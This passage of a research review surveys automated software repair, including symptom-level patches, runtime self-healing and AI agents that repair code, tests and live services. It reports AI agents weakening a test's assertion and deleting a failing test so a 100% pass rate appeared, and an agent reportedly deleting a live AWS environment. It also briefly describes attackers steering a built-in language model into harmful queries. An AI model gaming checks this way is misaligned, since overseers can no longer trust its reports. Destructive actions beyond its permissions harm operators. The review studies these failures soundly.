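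Codex produced 153 patches that met this standard and Kumushi produced 152. Three raters, who did not know which agent had written each patch, classified 34 of Codex's (22%) and 23 of Kumushi's (15%) as symptom fixes. These 57 patches, almost one in five, had passed every automated check without repairing the fault. The most common kind, with 20 patches, was a guard at the crash site.

One example is a bug in libsndfile, a library that reads audio files. The header of a compressed file gives the size of each block of sound, and the decoder assumed that this size would follow a rule. A malformed header could make the decoder write past the end of its memory. Kumushi's patch checks the size when the library opens the file and rejects the file if the size breaks the rule. Codex had identified the same rule before producing its patch, but the patch mainly skips writes that would go past the end.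 This prevents the crash, but the library still decodes the file despite its malformed header.

Here the root-cause fix refuses the input and the symptom fix accepts it, the reverse of the PHP case. A patch can be right to refuse an input that isn't legitimate, such as an audio file with an impossible header. A call to range() with a number and a numeric string is legitimate, so a patch should accept it. A crash report doesn't show whether an input is legitimate, so a reviewer has to check the program's documentation, its specification or how people use it.

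A patch that fixes the root cause can still change something else. Kumushi repaired more root causes than Codex, but raters also flagged unrelated edits in more of its patches (28%, against 22% for Codex). For the 144 vulnerabilities where both agents had a passing patch, the raters still preferred Kumushi's more often, choosing it for 68 and Codex's for 39, and judging the two equal for 37. The raters agreed with one another only moderately.

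### How often each failure occurs

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested separately for incomplete fixes and lost features. They studied 41 vulnerabilities that can be attacked through a language model built into the software. For example, an attacker may get the model to write a harmful database query, which the program then runs. Each vulnerability came with several versions of the attack and a set of tests for normal use.

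Five repair agents, each running four different models, produced 571 failed repairs in total. In 219 of these (38%), normal use still worked but at least one attack succeeded. In 120 (21%), the patch blocked every attack but broke normal use. The rest included patches that failed both kinds of test, would not compile or changed the wrong code. The study's categories overlap, so these percentages are approximate.

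One of the failed patches was for LlamaIndex, a toolkit that connects language models to data. LlamaIndex ran model-written queries on SQLite, a database system whose ATTACH DATABASE command let an attacker create files on the machine. An agent's patch refused any query containing certain dangerous words, so it also refused harmless queries that used a name such as "attach". The developers instead used SQLite's permission system to forbid attaching a database, which let ordinary queries continue to work.

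The other patch was incomplete. ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program, displayed web code from a model without removing harmful scripts. An agent made the code harmless in the part of the program that normally prepares messages, but already formatted messages bypassed that part. The developers restored the cleaning at the final display stage, which every message passes through.

Both of the developers' patches act just before the harm would occur, while the good libsndfile patch acts much earlier, when the program opens the file. There is no single right place for a security check, but every harmful input must pass through it, and the program must have enough information at that point to tell harmful inputs from legitimate ones.

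In *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, March 2026), a Gemini Flash model wrote 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. On scales from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.832 for functionality and 0.251 for security. Al-Maamari concludes that models reliably preserve existing behaviour but struggle to fix the vulnerability, which seems to make lost features a minor concern.

The functionality score is

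F = (tests that pass with the model's patch) / (tests that pass with the human patch).

If 1,000 tests pass with the human patch and 999 with the model's, F is 0.999, the median score in the study. A feature covered by only one of those tests adds 0.001 to the score, and a feature with no test adds nothing. The defensive range() patch passed all the existing tests, so it would score 1 for functionality, and the study's checks would class it as fully correct. The score therefore cannot detect the loss of unspecified behaviour.

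The formula also helps explain how the study can class 51.4% of the patches as failing on both security and functionality despite the high average functionality score. A patch falls into that class if it does not stop the attack and fails even one functional test, so its functionality score may still be close to 1.

In this study, only one of the 80 patches that stopped the attack broke an existing test, so successful security patches seldom caused damage that the tests could detect. But in the study by Le, Shi and Xing, patches written with Opus 4.7 also passed the regression suite for 94.6% of bugs, and a third of the patches that stopped the PoC still failed the developer's test.

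The way the models worked probably explains part of the difference. Al-Maamari's model received the vulnerable code and the type of vulnerability, and wrote each patch in one attempt without running anything. It could not keep editing until an attack stopped working, so many of its patches left the hole open. An agent that can run an attack input will often keep editing until the attack fails, and refusing the input is one of the quickest ways to make it fail.

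### Attacking the repaired program

One way to find incomplete fixes is to attack each patched program. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one agent writes a patch and another tries to exploit the result. The next patch must block any new attack that works. They tested the system on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, mainly with Claude Haiku 4.5.

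In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent found another way to exploit the same vulnerability after the patch blocked the first attack. With three other models, the share ranged from 31% to 47%. A check that only required blocking the first attack would have accepted all of these patches.

The researchers also wrote attacks that neither agent could see and ran them on the finished patches. On average, P2Patch blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix stops, compared with 78.1% when the same model wrote a patch in a single pass. The two methods scored the same on 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities, so the gain came from the other 20. P2Patch cost $2.09 per vulnerability and the single pass cost $0.45.

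For 40 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers had found attacks that still worked after the official fix. P2Patch blocked an average of 62.5% of these attacks, compared with 42.1% for the single pass. One of the gaps was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A 2016 fix was supposed to stop an archive from writing files outside the chosen folder. It checked only whether each file's full path began with the folder's path, so if the folder was /tmp/x/target, a file bound for /tmp/x/target_EVIL passed. The maintainers closed the gap more than nine years later. A developers' fix can therefore be incomplete even when it is a good guide to which features the program should keep.

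All of these percentages count blocked attacks, so a patch that stopped plexus-utils from unpacking any archive would score 100% on all of them. To catch such patches, Iranmanesh and colleagues relied on the projects' existing tests and on two human reviewers, who looked for unintended changes in functionality, among other problems. The reviewers rejected one finished patch from Haiku and 26 from another model, GPT-5.6-luna. The paper does not report how many of these had removed a feature.

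The repeated attacks could even make lost features more likely, since each one gives the patching agent another input to block without showing it any behaviour to preserve. One remedy is to add a legitimate input for every attack. For an archive tool, these could include a file in a subfolder, a link that stays inside the target folder and a file named "..notes.txt", which a crude filter for ".." would reject. If the old program unpacks all three correctly and the patched one does not, the patch has removed something that users may need.

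## Systems and test suites that repair themselves

A tester can try legitimate inputs on a patch only if they have time before it takes effect. Some systems repair themselves while they run, so the repaired program is already serving users before anyone looks at the change.

The usual argument for letting a system repair itself is that a crash would do more harm. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once. In older versions, one malformed image sent to certain models could crash the whole server and make everyone else's requests fail. A repair that rejected only the bad image would have let the other requests continue.

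### Continuing through memory errors

Programs written in C can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, which may overwrite something else or let an attacker take control. A "safe" compiler adds a check to each memory access and stops the program at the first bad one. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, kept the checks but changed what happens when one fails:

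- If the program tries to write outside the proper block of memory, the added code discards the value.
- If it tries to read outside the block, the added code invents a value and supplies that.
- In both cases, the program continues as if nothing had gone wrong.

The wrong invented values can leave a program in an endless loop. Midnight Commander, a file manager, had a loop that could run past the end of a buffer searching for "/", and it would never stop if the invented values didn't include that character. The compiler therefore goes through all the small integers, one of which is the code for "/". It supplies 0 and 1 most often because programs read those values most.

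Rinard and colleagues tested five widely used programs with known memory errors.

| Program | Cause of the error | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Apache (web server) | A rule for rewriting web addresses picked out more than ten parts of an address | No difference, because rules can refer to only ten parts |
| Pine (email reader) | A sender field contained many special characters | No difference, because the message list shows only the start of a long field |
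| Sendmail (mail server) | An attacker sent a specially built address | Sendmail rejected the address as too long |
| Mutt (email reader) | A folder's name grew more than expected when Mutt converted it | An error for that folder, while other folders still opened |
| Midnight Commander | An archive contained many links | The links appeared as broken |

Stopping at the first error worked much worse for most of these programs. Pine exited every time it started because the message that triggered the error was still in the mailbox. The user had to remove it with other software. Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to check for work, so the version that stopped at errors could not run. Apache was less affected because it replaces worker processes that die, but under attack the failure-oblivious version still handled about 5.7 times as many requests as the version that stopped at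 errors.

The researchers also ran their project's website on the failure-oblivious Apache for nine months and received no complaints. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because they chose programs with one kind of error and were often the users themselves.

Invented values and discarded writes do no harm when nothing important depends on them, as in Apache, or when a later check rejects the damaged data, as in Sendmail. Mutt was safe because the mail server had no folder with the shortened name. If it had, Mutt might have opened the wrong folder without reporting an error.

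Servers also benefit from what Rinard and colleagues call short error propagation distances. A server answers one request after another, so a wrong value produced during one request seldom affects later ones. In a long numerical calculation, a single invented number can affect every later result, and the researchers considered their method less suitable for such programs.

A server can return wrong answers without failing. Rinard's *Survival Techniques for Computer Programs* describes a related method for programs that gradually use up memory. The method gives the leaking code a fixed number of memory slots and reuses the oldest. To test the effect of too few slots, Rinard set the number too low at three places in Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. At one place, Squid fetched some pages again. At another, it stopped answering administrators' monitoring queries, and at the third,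 it sometimes answered them with wrong values. Web pages still loaded normally, so an administrator could have been reading false figures about a server that seemed healthy.

### A short list of properties that must hold

In *Building Resilient Systems Using Acceptability-Oriented Computing*, Rinard defends letting a faulty program continue, arguing that large programs always contain undetected errors and that fixing a known error is risky because other code may depend on it. Instead of aiming for perfection, developers should write down a few simple properties the program must satisfy to be acceptable, then add code that enforces them. The list is deliberately incomplete because simple properties are easier to enforce correctly.

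His example is a program that stores a number under each name and returns the number on request. One property requires every answer to be zero or between the smallest and largest numbers stored. A filter on the program's output replaces any other answer with zero. Rinard points out that a program could satisfy this property by always returning zero. It could also return another name's number. If the program holds 10 for Alice and 12 for Bob, an answer of 12 for Alice passes the filter.

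Another property requires the program to keep running. When the program's table is full, a repair routine deletes an arbitrary entry to make room. The program continues, but looking up the deleted name now returns zero, as it would for a name that was never stored.

Acceptability properties therefore protect only the parts of a program's purpose that somebody has written down. In the customer-export example, "the export always finishes" is a reasonable property, and the patch that leaves out 300 customers satisfies it. A developer who knows the file is a backup can add a property about the number of records, but the enforcement code cannot detect that this property is missing.

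*Exploring the Acceptability Envelope* (Rinard, Cadar and Nguyen, 2005) tested how much damage a program can absorb under such a standard. The researchers altered 330 loops in Pine so that each could run one step too many or too few. Four of these errors each disabled a feature. After the researchers removed those four, Pine passed a test of ordinary tasks such as reading, forwarding and replying to messages, despite the 326 remaining errors.

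It still showed the wrong date and often stray characters in open messages, and the arrow keys could not reach the first message in a folder. The researchers called this acceptable, but conceded that stray characters might make longer messages too hard to read. Someone who needed to know when a message was sent might have found the wrong dates unacceptable.

In one of the four disabling errors, the survival technique itself spread the damage. The compiler in this experiment redirected stray accesses to the start of the same block of memory, because technical limits prevented it from discarding writes. When one loop ran an extra step, it overwrote the first item in the list of fields for a new message. That broke the whole list, and Pine would not send any mail because it could no longer find a recipient.

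### How ClearView builds a repair

Failure-oblivious computing responds to every memory error in the same way. ClearView, which Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009) describe in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, bases each repair on how the program normally behaves. It works on compiled Windows programs and does not need their source code. There are five steps:

1. **Learn.** ClearView watches normal runs and records invariants, which are properties that held every time the program reached a particular instruction. An invariant may state that a value is always one of a known set, never falls below a certain number, or never exceeds another value.
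2. **Detect a failure.** Monitors look for writes outside a block of memory and for attempts to run code from an illegal location. They stop the program when they find one.
3. **Find the violated invariants.** ClearView adds checks near the point of failure and waits for the failure to happen again. It looks for invariants that held in normal runs but not just before the failure.
4. **Enforce them.** It generates patches that make a violated invariant true again, for instance by raising a value to its usual minimum or skipping a function call.
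5. **Watch the result.** It applies a patch to the running program and counts a success if the program goes ten seconds without a crash or a detected failure. It continues to watch after that and can replace the patch later.

ClearView ranks the patches by the score

(s − f) + b,

where s counts a patch's successes, f counts its failures, and b is a bonus that the patch loses the first time it fails.

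In February 2008, eleven engineers from Sparta, an outside company hired by DARPA, attacked a version of the Firefox browser that ClearView was protecting. They had ClearView's source code and documentation, and used ten exploits, each aimed at a different fault. ClearView blocked all ten and, for seven of them, produced patches that let Firefox keep running through the attack. It took an average of 4.9 minutes to find a patch, whereas Perkins and colleagues cite an average of 28 days for developers to write and distribute a security fix.

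ClearView could have repaired two of the other three faults with different settings or more training pages. The third needed a kind of invariant that ClearView could not learn. The attackers also compared the patched and unpatched browsers on 57 ordinary web pages and found no difference.

Qi and colleagues later re-examined the patches. They counted 9 of the 10 vulnerabilities as successfully patched and judged at least 4 of the patches correct. Up to 5 patches therefore stopped an attack but were not shown to give the intended behaviour on every input. Martin Rinard took part in both studies, so the check was not fully independent.

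### Rare behaviour that looks like a fault

Before the trial, ClearView had learned Firefox's normal behaviour from only twelve web pages. One of the ten exploits made Firefox calculate a negative length for a piece of text, which a later instruction treated as a very large positive number. The length had always been at least one on the twelve pages, so ClearView's patch stopped the attack by changing any smaller length to one.

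The patch would also change a length of zero to one, although empty text is often legitimate. The Firefox developers' fix rejected only negative lengths. In the notation used earlier, negative lengths belong to W, the inputs the old program got wrong. If a normal page can produce a length of zero at that point, zero belongs to D minus W, and the patch has caused behaviour drift.

Some ClearView patches let an instruction call only the functions it called during learning. If a page uses a rare but legitimate feature, the patch may skip the call or substitute a different function. ClearView limits this risk by enforcing an invariant only after linking it to a failure. Learning from more users would reduce the risk further. But learning made Firefox load pages about 300 times more slowly, so Perkins and colleagues proposed dividing the work among many machines.

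ClearView keeps watching a program after patching it, but detects only crashes and the failures that its monitors recognise. It would therefore count a patch as a success even if the patch made Firefox display the wrong text. Perkins and colleagues accept that a patch may impair a program, but argue that closing a security hole can justify this.

Human fixes can remove more functionality than automated ones. One exploit used a fault in Firefox's support for an extension to the GIF image format, and the developers fixed it by removing that support. With changed settings, ClearView patched the same fault by replacing a negative position in a buffer with zero, and Firefox then displayed the attacker's image correctly.

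### Language models that repair a running program

ClearView can apply only a few kinds of repair. *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing* (2024) describes Healer, which instead has a language model write a new repair for each error that interrupts a program. The model receives the details of the error and writes code to change the program's current state, such as the values of its variables. The source code stays the same, so the fault remains for the next run.

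Tan and colleagues tested Healer and three general coding agents on 265 crashes from 18 real Python projects. The coding agents could read the project's code and inspect the paused program before submitting a repair. Healer could do neither and worked only from the crash details it was sent. After each repair, the program resumed after the failed statement without retrying it, so the repair had to supply any result that statement should have produced.

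The best combination, OpenAI's agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6-Terra, got the program to finish the interrupted operation in 101 cases (38%), and the result passed the project's test in 76 (29%). A quarter of the finished operations failed the test. With Healer and the same model, 78 finished and 45 passed, so 42% of the finished operations failed. An operator who checked only that the program was still running would have counted all of these operations as successes.

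These rates come from a selected set of crashes, 62% of them from two numerical libraries, pandas and numpy. Tan and colleagues excluded errors from which a program could not resume, and they ran each combination once per crash.

A repair can also pass the test but affect something else later. Pillow, a Python library for handling images, stopped with an error when it reached the end of an incomplete file. An agent's repair switched on a setting that lets incomplete images load. The setting applies to the whole program, so Pillow also skipped some integrity checks on later images.

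Tan and colleagues built HealGuard to catch such effects. Developers list the operations they want to protect, such as deleting a file, running a command or checking an image. HealGuard marks every value that a repair creates or changes, then traces where those values go. If a marked value might influence a protected operation, HealGuard rejects the repair or blocks the operation.

HealGuard flagged 95 of the 545 repaired runs that had passed their tests (17.4%). In the flagged cases the researchers inspected, the repair had deleted a cache file, run another program or changed a setting that disabled later checks. HealGuard raises many false alarms, so 17.4% is not the rate of harmful repairs. In a separate trial where each case was known to be safe or unsafe, it caught all 342 unsafe cases but also blocked 234 of the 342 safe ones (68%).

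HealGuard protects only the operations that developers list, so, like a list of acceptability properties, it misses anything they leave out. Rejecting a repair does not undo data changes or file deletions that the agent may already have made, either in failed attempts or while running code to inspect the paused program. Tan and colleagues advise against using such repairs in production without declared protections and stronger isolation.

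### Agents that fix live services

Operations agents respond to incidents in computer networks and online services. They may restart a service, roll it back to an earlier version, redirect traffic or change a setting. These actions affect the live system directly, so a mistake can cause an outage even if no one has changed the code.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that deciding whether to act is harder than choosing an action. Restarting a service can corrupt its work in progress, and rolling back a healthy copy can reduce capacity just as demand rises. The proposed agent can therefore also gather more evidence, call a person or do nothing.

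Another approach is to restrict what an agent may do alone. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, classifies an action as low-risk if operators have a well-tested way to reverse it, and classifies changes to a database's structure and permanent changes to settings as high-risk. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent that responds to cyberattacks. The agent can isolate an email or end a login session by itself, but it needs a person's approval to wipe data or destroy a credential. It prepares a script to reverse each action and first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network. The simulation can show, for example, that the action would cut off the only working name server.

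A reversible action can still do harm. If an agent ends a user's session, the user can log in again but may have lost unsaved work.

There is less measured evidence for these agents than for runtime repair. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports no critical incidents. It gives the rate of automatic rollbacks only as "a small percentage" of attempts, which is too vague to compare with other systems.

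A disputed incident at Amazon shows why an agent's permissions matter. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to one system in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon did not address the reported deletion in its statement.

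The two accounts give different causes, but in both, access controls should have limited the changes. The Decoder reports that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents before someone removed the reference. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

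### Tests that update themselves

Automatic repair can also change the tests. A user-interface test operates a program through its on-screen controls, for example by clicking "Login" and checking that the next page appears. It finds each button or field with a locator, such as a label or a position in the page's code. If a developer renames the button, a test that looks for the old label fails even though the program works. A self-healing test tool looks for the most likely replacement and updates the locator.

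The tool can fail to find a replacement. *AI-powered software testing tools* (2024) describes a trial of a commercial product, Parasoft Selenic, on two Java projects. Selenic repaired every affected locator in one project. In the larger one, it could not follow an element that had changed from an input field to a button, and it repaired a locator in some tests but not in others. These failures waste time, but they lead somebody to look at the test.

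A wrong replacement is more dangerous because the test passes. Suppose a developer accidentally removes the "Save" button from a page that also has a "Save draft" button. A self-healing tool may switch to "Save draft", and the test will then miss that users can't save their final version. *The Future of Software Testing* (2024) warns that automatic updates can hide real regressions when the meaning of a step has changed.

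Snapshot tests carry a similar risk. They compare a program's output with a stored copy of earlier output, and some self-healing systems replace that copy when the two differ. For example, a snapshot of the customer-export page might read "10,000 records exported". After the patch that skips nameless customers, the page reads "9,700 records exported" and the test correctly fails. If a tool then updates the snapshot, 9,700 becomes the expected number, and a later patch that restores the missing customers will fail the test.

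Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a system of language-model agents that wrote, ran and repaired interface tests for a business application. Over 126 days, the system produced 300 reports covering 636 test runs, of which 204 (32%) passed. Of the ten groups of tests, only one passed at the first attempt, and seven eventually passed after repairs.

Some tests passed because the agents had weakened them. One test required a value to equal 5. On the fourth repair, an agent changed the check to accept almost any value other than zero or an empty one. In another group, an agent deleted a test it had repeatedly failed to repair, and the system then reported a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. Lee documents these as individual cases, so they do not show how often self-healing tests hide faults.

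Lee attributes both cases to the lack of a separate statement of what the test was meant to protect. The agents received the result of each run, but without that statement they could not tell whether the expected value of 5 was out of date or the program was wrong. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to a test's expected result and any deletion of a test.

Changes to locators also need to be visible. *A Multi-Year Grey Literature Review on AI-assisted Test Automation* (2024) describes how testRigor, a commercial tool, marks a healed step in orange instead of green, displays the old and new versions of the test, and lets the user go back to the old one. This helps only if someone checks the orange steps. According to *Self-Healing Software Systems* (2025), a person often still has to decide whether a test failed at random or because of a real regression.

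### Stopping, degrading visibly or continuing

A system that encounters an error can stop, continue with a loss that users can see, or continue as if nothing had happened. The right choice depends on how much harm a wrong result would do and whether anyone could trace and undo it.

Stopping suits programs whose results must be exact, such as compilers. The log should record the input and the program's state so that a developer can reproduce the failure. Rollback means returning stored data to its last consistent state. The system must also set aside the input that caused the failure, or it may stop again at every restart, as Pine did. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) separates the recovery of a process from the recovery of its data, so that small parts of a system can restart without interrupting the whole.

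Degrading visibly suits work that divides into independent pieces. The customer export could write the 9,700 records it can handle, label the file incomplete and list the 300 it left out. That notice has to reach whoever uses the file, so a technical log entry is not enough. If the file is a backup, the system should also keep the last complete backup until someone has dealt with the missing records.

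A system that continues silently after a repair needs the most support. Its log has to show every value that the repair invented or changed and which later results depended on those values. Rollback needs a copy of the program's state from before the repair, but restoring that copy will not recall an email or reverse a payment, so the system has to hold back such actions until the effects of the repair are gone. Rinard's overview of his group's work describes recovery shepherding, which does part of this by tracking the effects of a repair, keeping them inside the running program and detaching once none remain.

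Even with better tools, logging errors does not ensure that anyone fixes them. Rinard notes in his work on acceptability that a system that survives its errors gives people less reason to fix them, so errors can go unrepaired until the system is mostly broken. His group's failure-oblivious Sendmail delivered all its messages correctly, and only the log showed that it made a memory error every time it woke up.

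## Repeated repairs to the same code

Once someone accepts a patch, the patched program becomes the baseline for the next repair. Suppose the company with the customer export accepted the clumsier patch, which wrongly leaves out the 40 customers with one-letter names. When an agent later changes the same function, comparing the new version with the previous one shows no difference for these customers, because both leave them out.

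A reviewer normally sees only the change from one version to the next. Ten changes can each look harmless and still add up to one that nobody would have accepted all at once.

### The same task from two starting points

This effect is hard to measure by watching an agent work through a series of tasks. A later task may fail because it is difficult or because the agent's earlier changes got in the way. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these causes by running each later task twice. One run started from code in which the project's developers had done the earlier tasks, and the other from code in which the agent had done them. The agent, instructions and hidden tests were the same in both. Each task began with a fresh conversation, so only the code carried over.

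The study used 100 sequences of three tasks each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The researchers first checked that the developers' patches, applied in order, kept passing the tests for all earlier tasks, except where a later change deliberately replaced the tested behaviour. They then ran each of five coding systems with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), which gave 1,996 pairs of runs on later tasks.

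Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse. No run was repeated, but the first task in each sequence shows how much results vary by chance, because both runs start from identical code. On that task, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gap. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

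It was wider still when success also required the tests for earlier tasks to pass:

| Later tasks | Pairs of runs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Many of the inherited failures came from unfinished work rather than from changes that broke working code. When the second task starts, an earlier test fails only if the agent failed the first task, and agents solved about 43% of first tasks. In 28% of cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

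The 1.9% is low partly because nobody asked the agents to repair the earlier failures, and they could not see the tests. But the failures also hindered the new work. On the same 1,349 tasks, counting only whether agents solved the new task, they succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own code than from the developers' code. For example, in a library that reads lists of file changes, an agent wrote a function that failed the hidden tests because it dropped the line endings when splitting text into lines. On its next task, the agent copied that method into another part of the library and failed again. When the same agent started that task from the developers' code, it used a correct method.

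The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code had passed every earlier test. After excluding tasks that the earlier changes had solved, Pan and colleagues found that agents' success rate was 2.7 points higher on their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 6.1 points higher. Over three tasks, most of the disadvantage therefore came from failures that tests could detect. One case in the study shows that agents can also leave problems that no current test detects.

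### A repair that covered only the tested calls

CronTab is part of a Python library that reads schedules for running jobs. An agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to make it work under Python 3. One obstacle was xrange, a function for counting through a loop, which Python 3 removed in favour of range.

The developers had solved this for the whole module with a few lines at the top, which made xrange another name for range under Python 3 and defined once which types count as numbers. The agent instead rewrote the individual calls inside the method the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one.

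Later commits from the project's history added code that used xrange and the shared definition of a number. For its third task, the agent had to let users write "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own version, 8 of the 10 tests failed because code unrelated to weekdays used xrange and the number definition, which were both undefined.

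The tests could not distinguish between the two patches when the agent made its change, because the difference affected only code that did not exist yet. The case is a little unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote the later code for a module that already had their definitions. Anyone writing it for the agent's version would have seen the error the first time they ran it. The failure is most likely where two versions of a program are developed separately and one takes changes from the other, as Debian's copy of OpenSSL does.

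### Agent code and human code that pass the same tests

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden drawbacks of this kind by comparing agent-written and human-written versions of the same functions. They took real issues from four benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept a rewritten version only if it passed every test the original passed and still failed the tests for the issue. An agent then tried to fix the issue, once in the human code and once in the rewritten code.

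On SWE-bench Verified, all four models did slightly worse on agent code:

| Model | Tasks | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 215 | 152 | 149 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 186 | 114 | 108 | −3.2 |
| GLM 4.7 | 207 | 137 | 131 | −2.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 233 | 173 | 162 | −4.7 |

None of these differences is convincing alone. The researchers ran each combination once and gave no margins of error for the solve rates, and a difference of three tasks in 215 could easily disappear on a second run. On the other benchmarks, three of the twelve results favoured agent code, by one or two tasks each. For instance, GPT-5 solved 18 of 36 tasks on agent code in a multilingual benchmark and 17 on human code.

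The pooled results are stronger. Across all models and benchmarks, agents solved the issue from only one of the two starting points in 454 cases. They succeeded only from human code in 292 of these and only from agent code in 162. If authorship made no difference, each count should be close to 227, and chance would seldom shift it by more than about 20. The cases are not fully independent because the models shared many tasks, but that would not easily explain such a large imbalance.

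About two-thirds of the net difference came from SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's audit of that benchmark found that some tests require details that the task description leaves out. An agent may pick up these details from the developers' code, which would give human code an advantage unrelated to quality.

Changes to input checks and error handling in the rewritten functions predicted which version would succeed, but standard measures of code complexity and length did not. If the agent's rewrite had changed either input checks or error handling, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high (interval 1.15 to 2.92). The existing tests had missed this behaviour drift, in which a rewritten function might, for example, substitute a default value where the original raised an error.

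Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the human version succeeded and the agent's rewrite differed from it in more than style. The follow-on repair left the difference unchanged in 86% of them. The model traced the failed test to that difference in only 21%, so most of the failures remain unexplained.

These results are not fully consistent with those of Pan and colleagues, who found no disadvantage in agent code that passed earlier tests. Differences in the tasks may explain this. Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite whole functions and then repair an issue involving them, whereas more than a quarter of the later tasks in Pan and colleagues' study did not depend on the earlier ones. The two studies also used different models. It is still unclear how much agent code hinders later repairs once it passes the available tests.

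### Longer sequences

*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two starting points on 304 bugs from 54 Python projects. The bugs formed 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, in which the fixes touched overlapping code. Across seven models, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when the developers had made the earlier fixes and 36.5% when the agents had made them. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next raised the average only to 36.9%.

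GPT-5.5's results show where in the chain the loss occurred:

| Position in the chain | On developers' fixes | On the agent's own fixes |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% |

Later bugs were not harder, since the model fixed more of them when it started from the developers' code. The other six models also fell further behind at each step.

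Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of these (48%), the same model fixed the bug when it started from the developers' code, so they attributed those failures to the agent's earlier changes. That share is probably too high, because they did each run only once and the agent might have fixed some of those bugs on a second attempt from its own code.

Among failures traced to a single shared file, earlier fixes that changed too little outnumbered those that changed too much by about nine to one. In one chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the issue named, and a later bug depended on the other three. In Amaranth, a hardware-design project, the agent instead changed too much, rewriting three files that the developers' fix did not change. The next issue involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

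The loss is larger than in Pan and colleagues' study partly because the chains contain only overlapping fixes. The researchers also kept a chain only if another model could fix more than half its bugs from the developers' starting point, so the selection favoured that starting point.

Larger tasks show a similar pattern. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents develop seven open-source projects through 98 dependent stages. Models that score over 80% on isolated tasks reached at most 38% on a measure that combines completed features with avoided regressions. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but the regressions they left unrepaired affected later stages until progress stalled.

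### How often a change breaks existing tests

In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) measured how often an agent's change breaks something that already has a test. They gave seven agents 199 tasks on Scorch, a compiler for numerical programs. Scorch's test suite suits this purpose because it runs many randomly generated inputs and usually compares the results with those of PyTorch, an established library.

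| Agent's model | Tasks passed | Changes that broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% |

Claude improved on both measures. The three OpenAI models, run in the company's Codex agent, passed more tasks with each release, but GPT-5.4 broke existing tests more often than the model before it. A model that scores higher on new tasks therefore doesn't necessarily do less damage. An agent's own tests can also miss the damage. In 19 of GPT-5.5's failed runs, every test the agent had added passed while an existing test broke.

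These rates are not estimates for ordinary repairs, because all the tasks came from one codebase, all but five asked for new features, and agents were told not to run the tests. Newer models have since replaced all five models tested. The breaks in the table are also relatively easy to deal with, because anyone who runs the existing tests before accepting the change will find them.

### Selecting the tests a change could affect

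Running every test after every edit can take too long in a large project, and running only the tests near the edited file misses code that depends on it from elsewhere. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, describe a tool that gives an agent a list of the tests most likely to matter. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the project's Python files and records which functions call one another and which files import one another.
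2. It links each test to the code it probably checks, mainly by matching names. A file called test_export.py, for instance, would go with export.py.
3. It scores each test by its connection to the changed file and selects up to 50.
4. It writes the links to a text file. A short set of instructions tells the agent to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

The score in step 3 is

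score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence,

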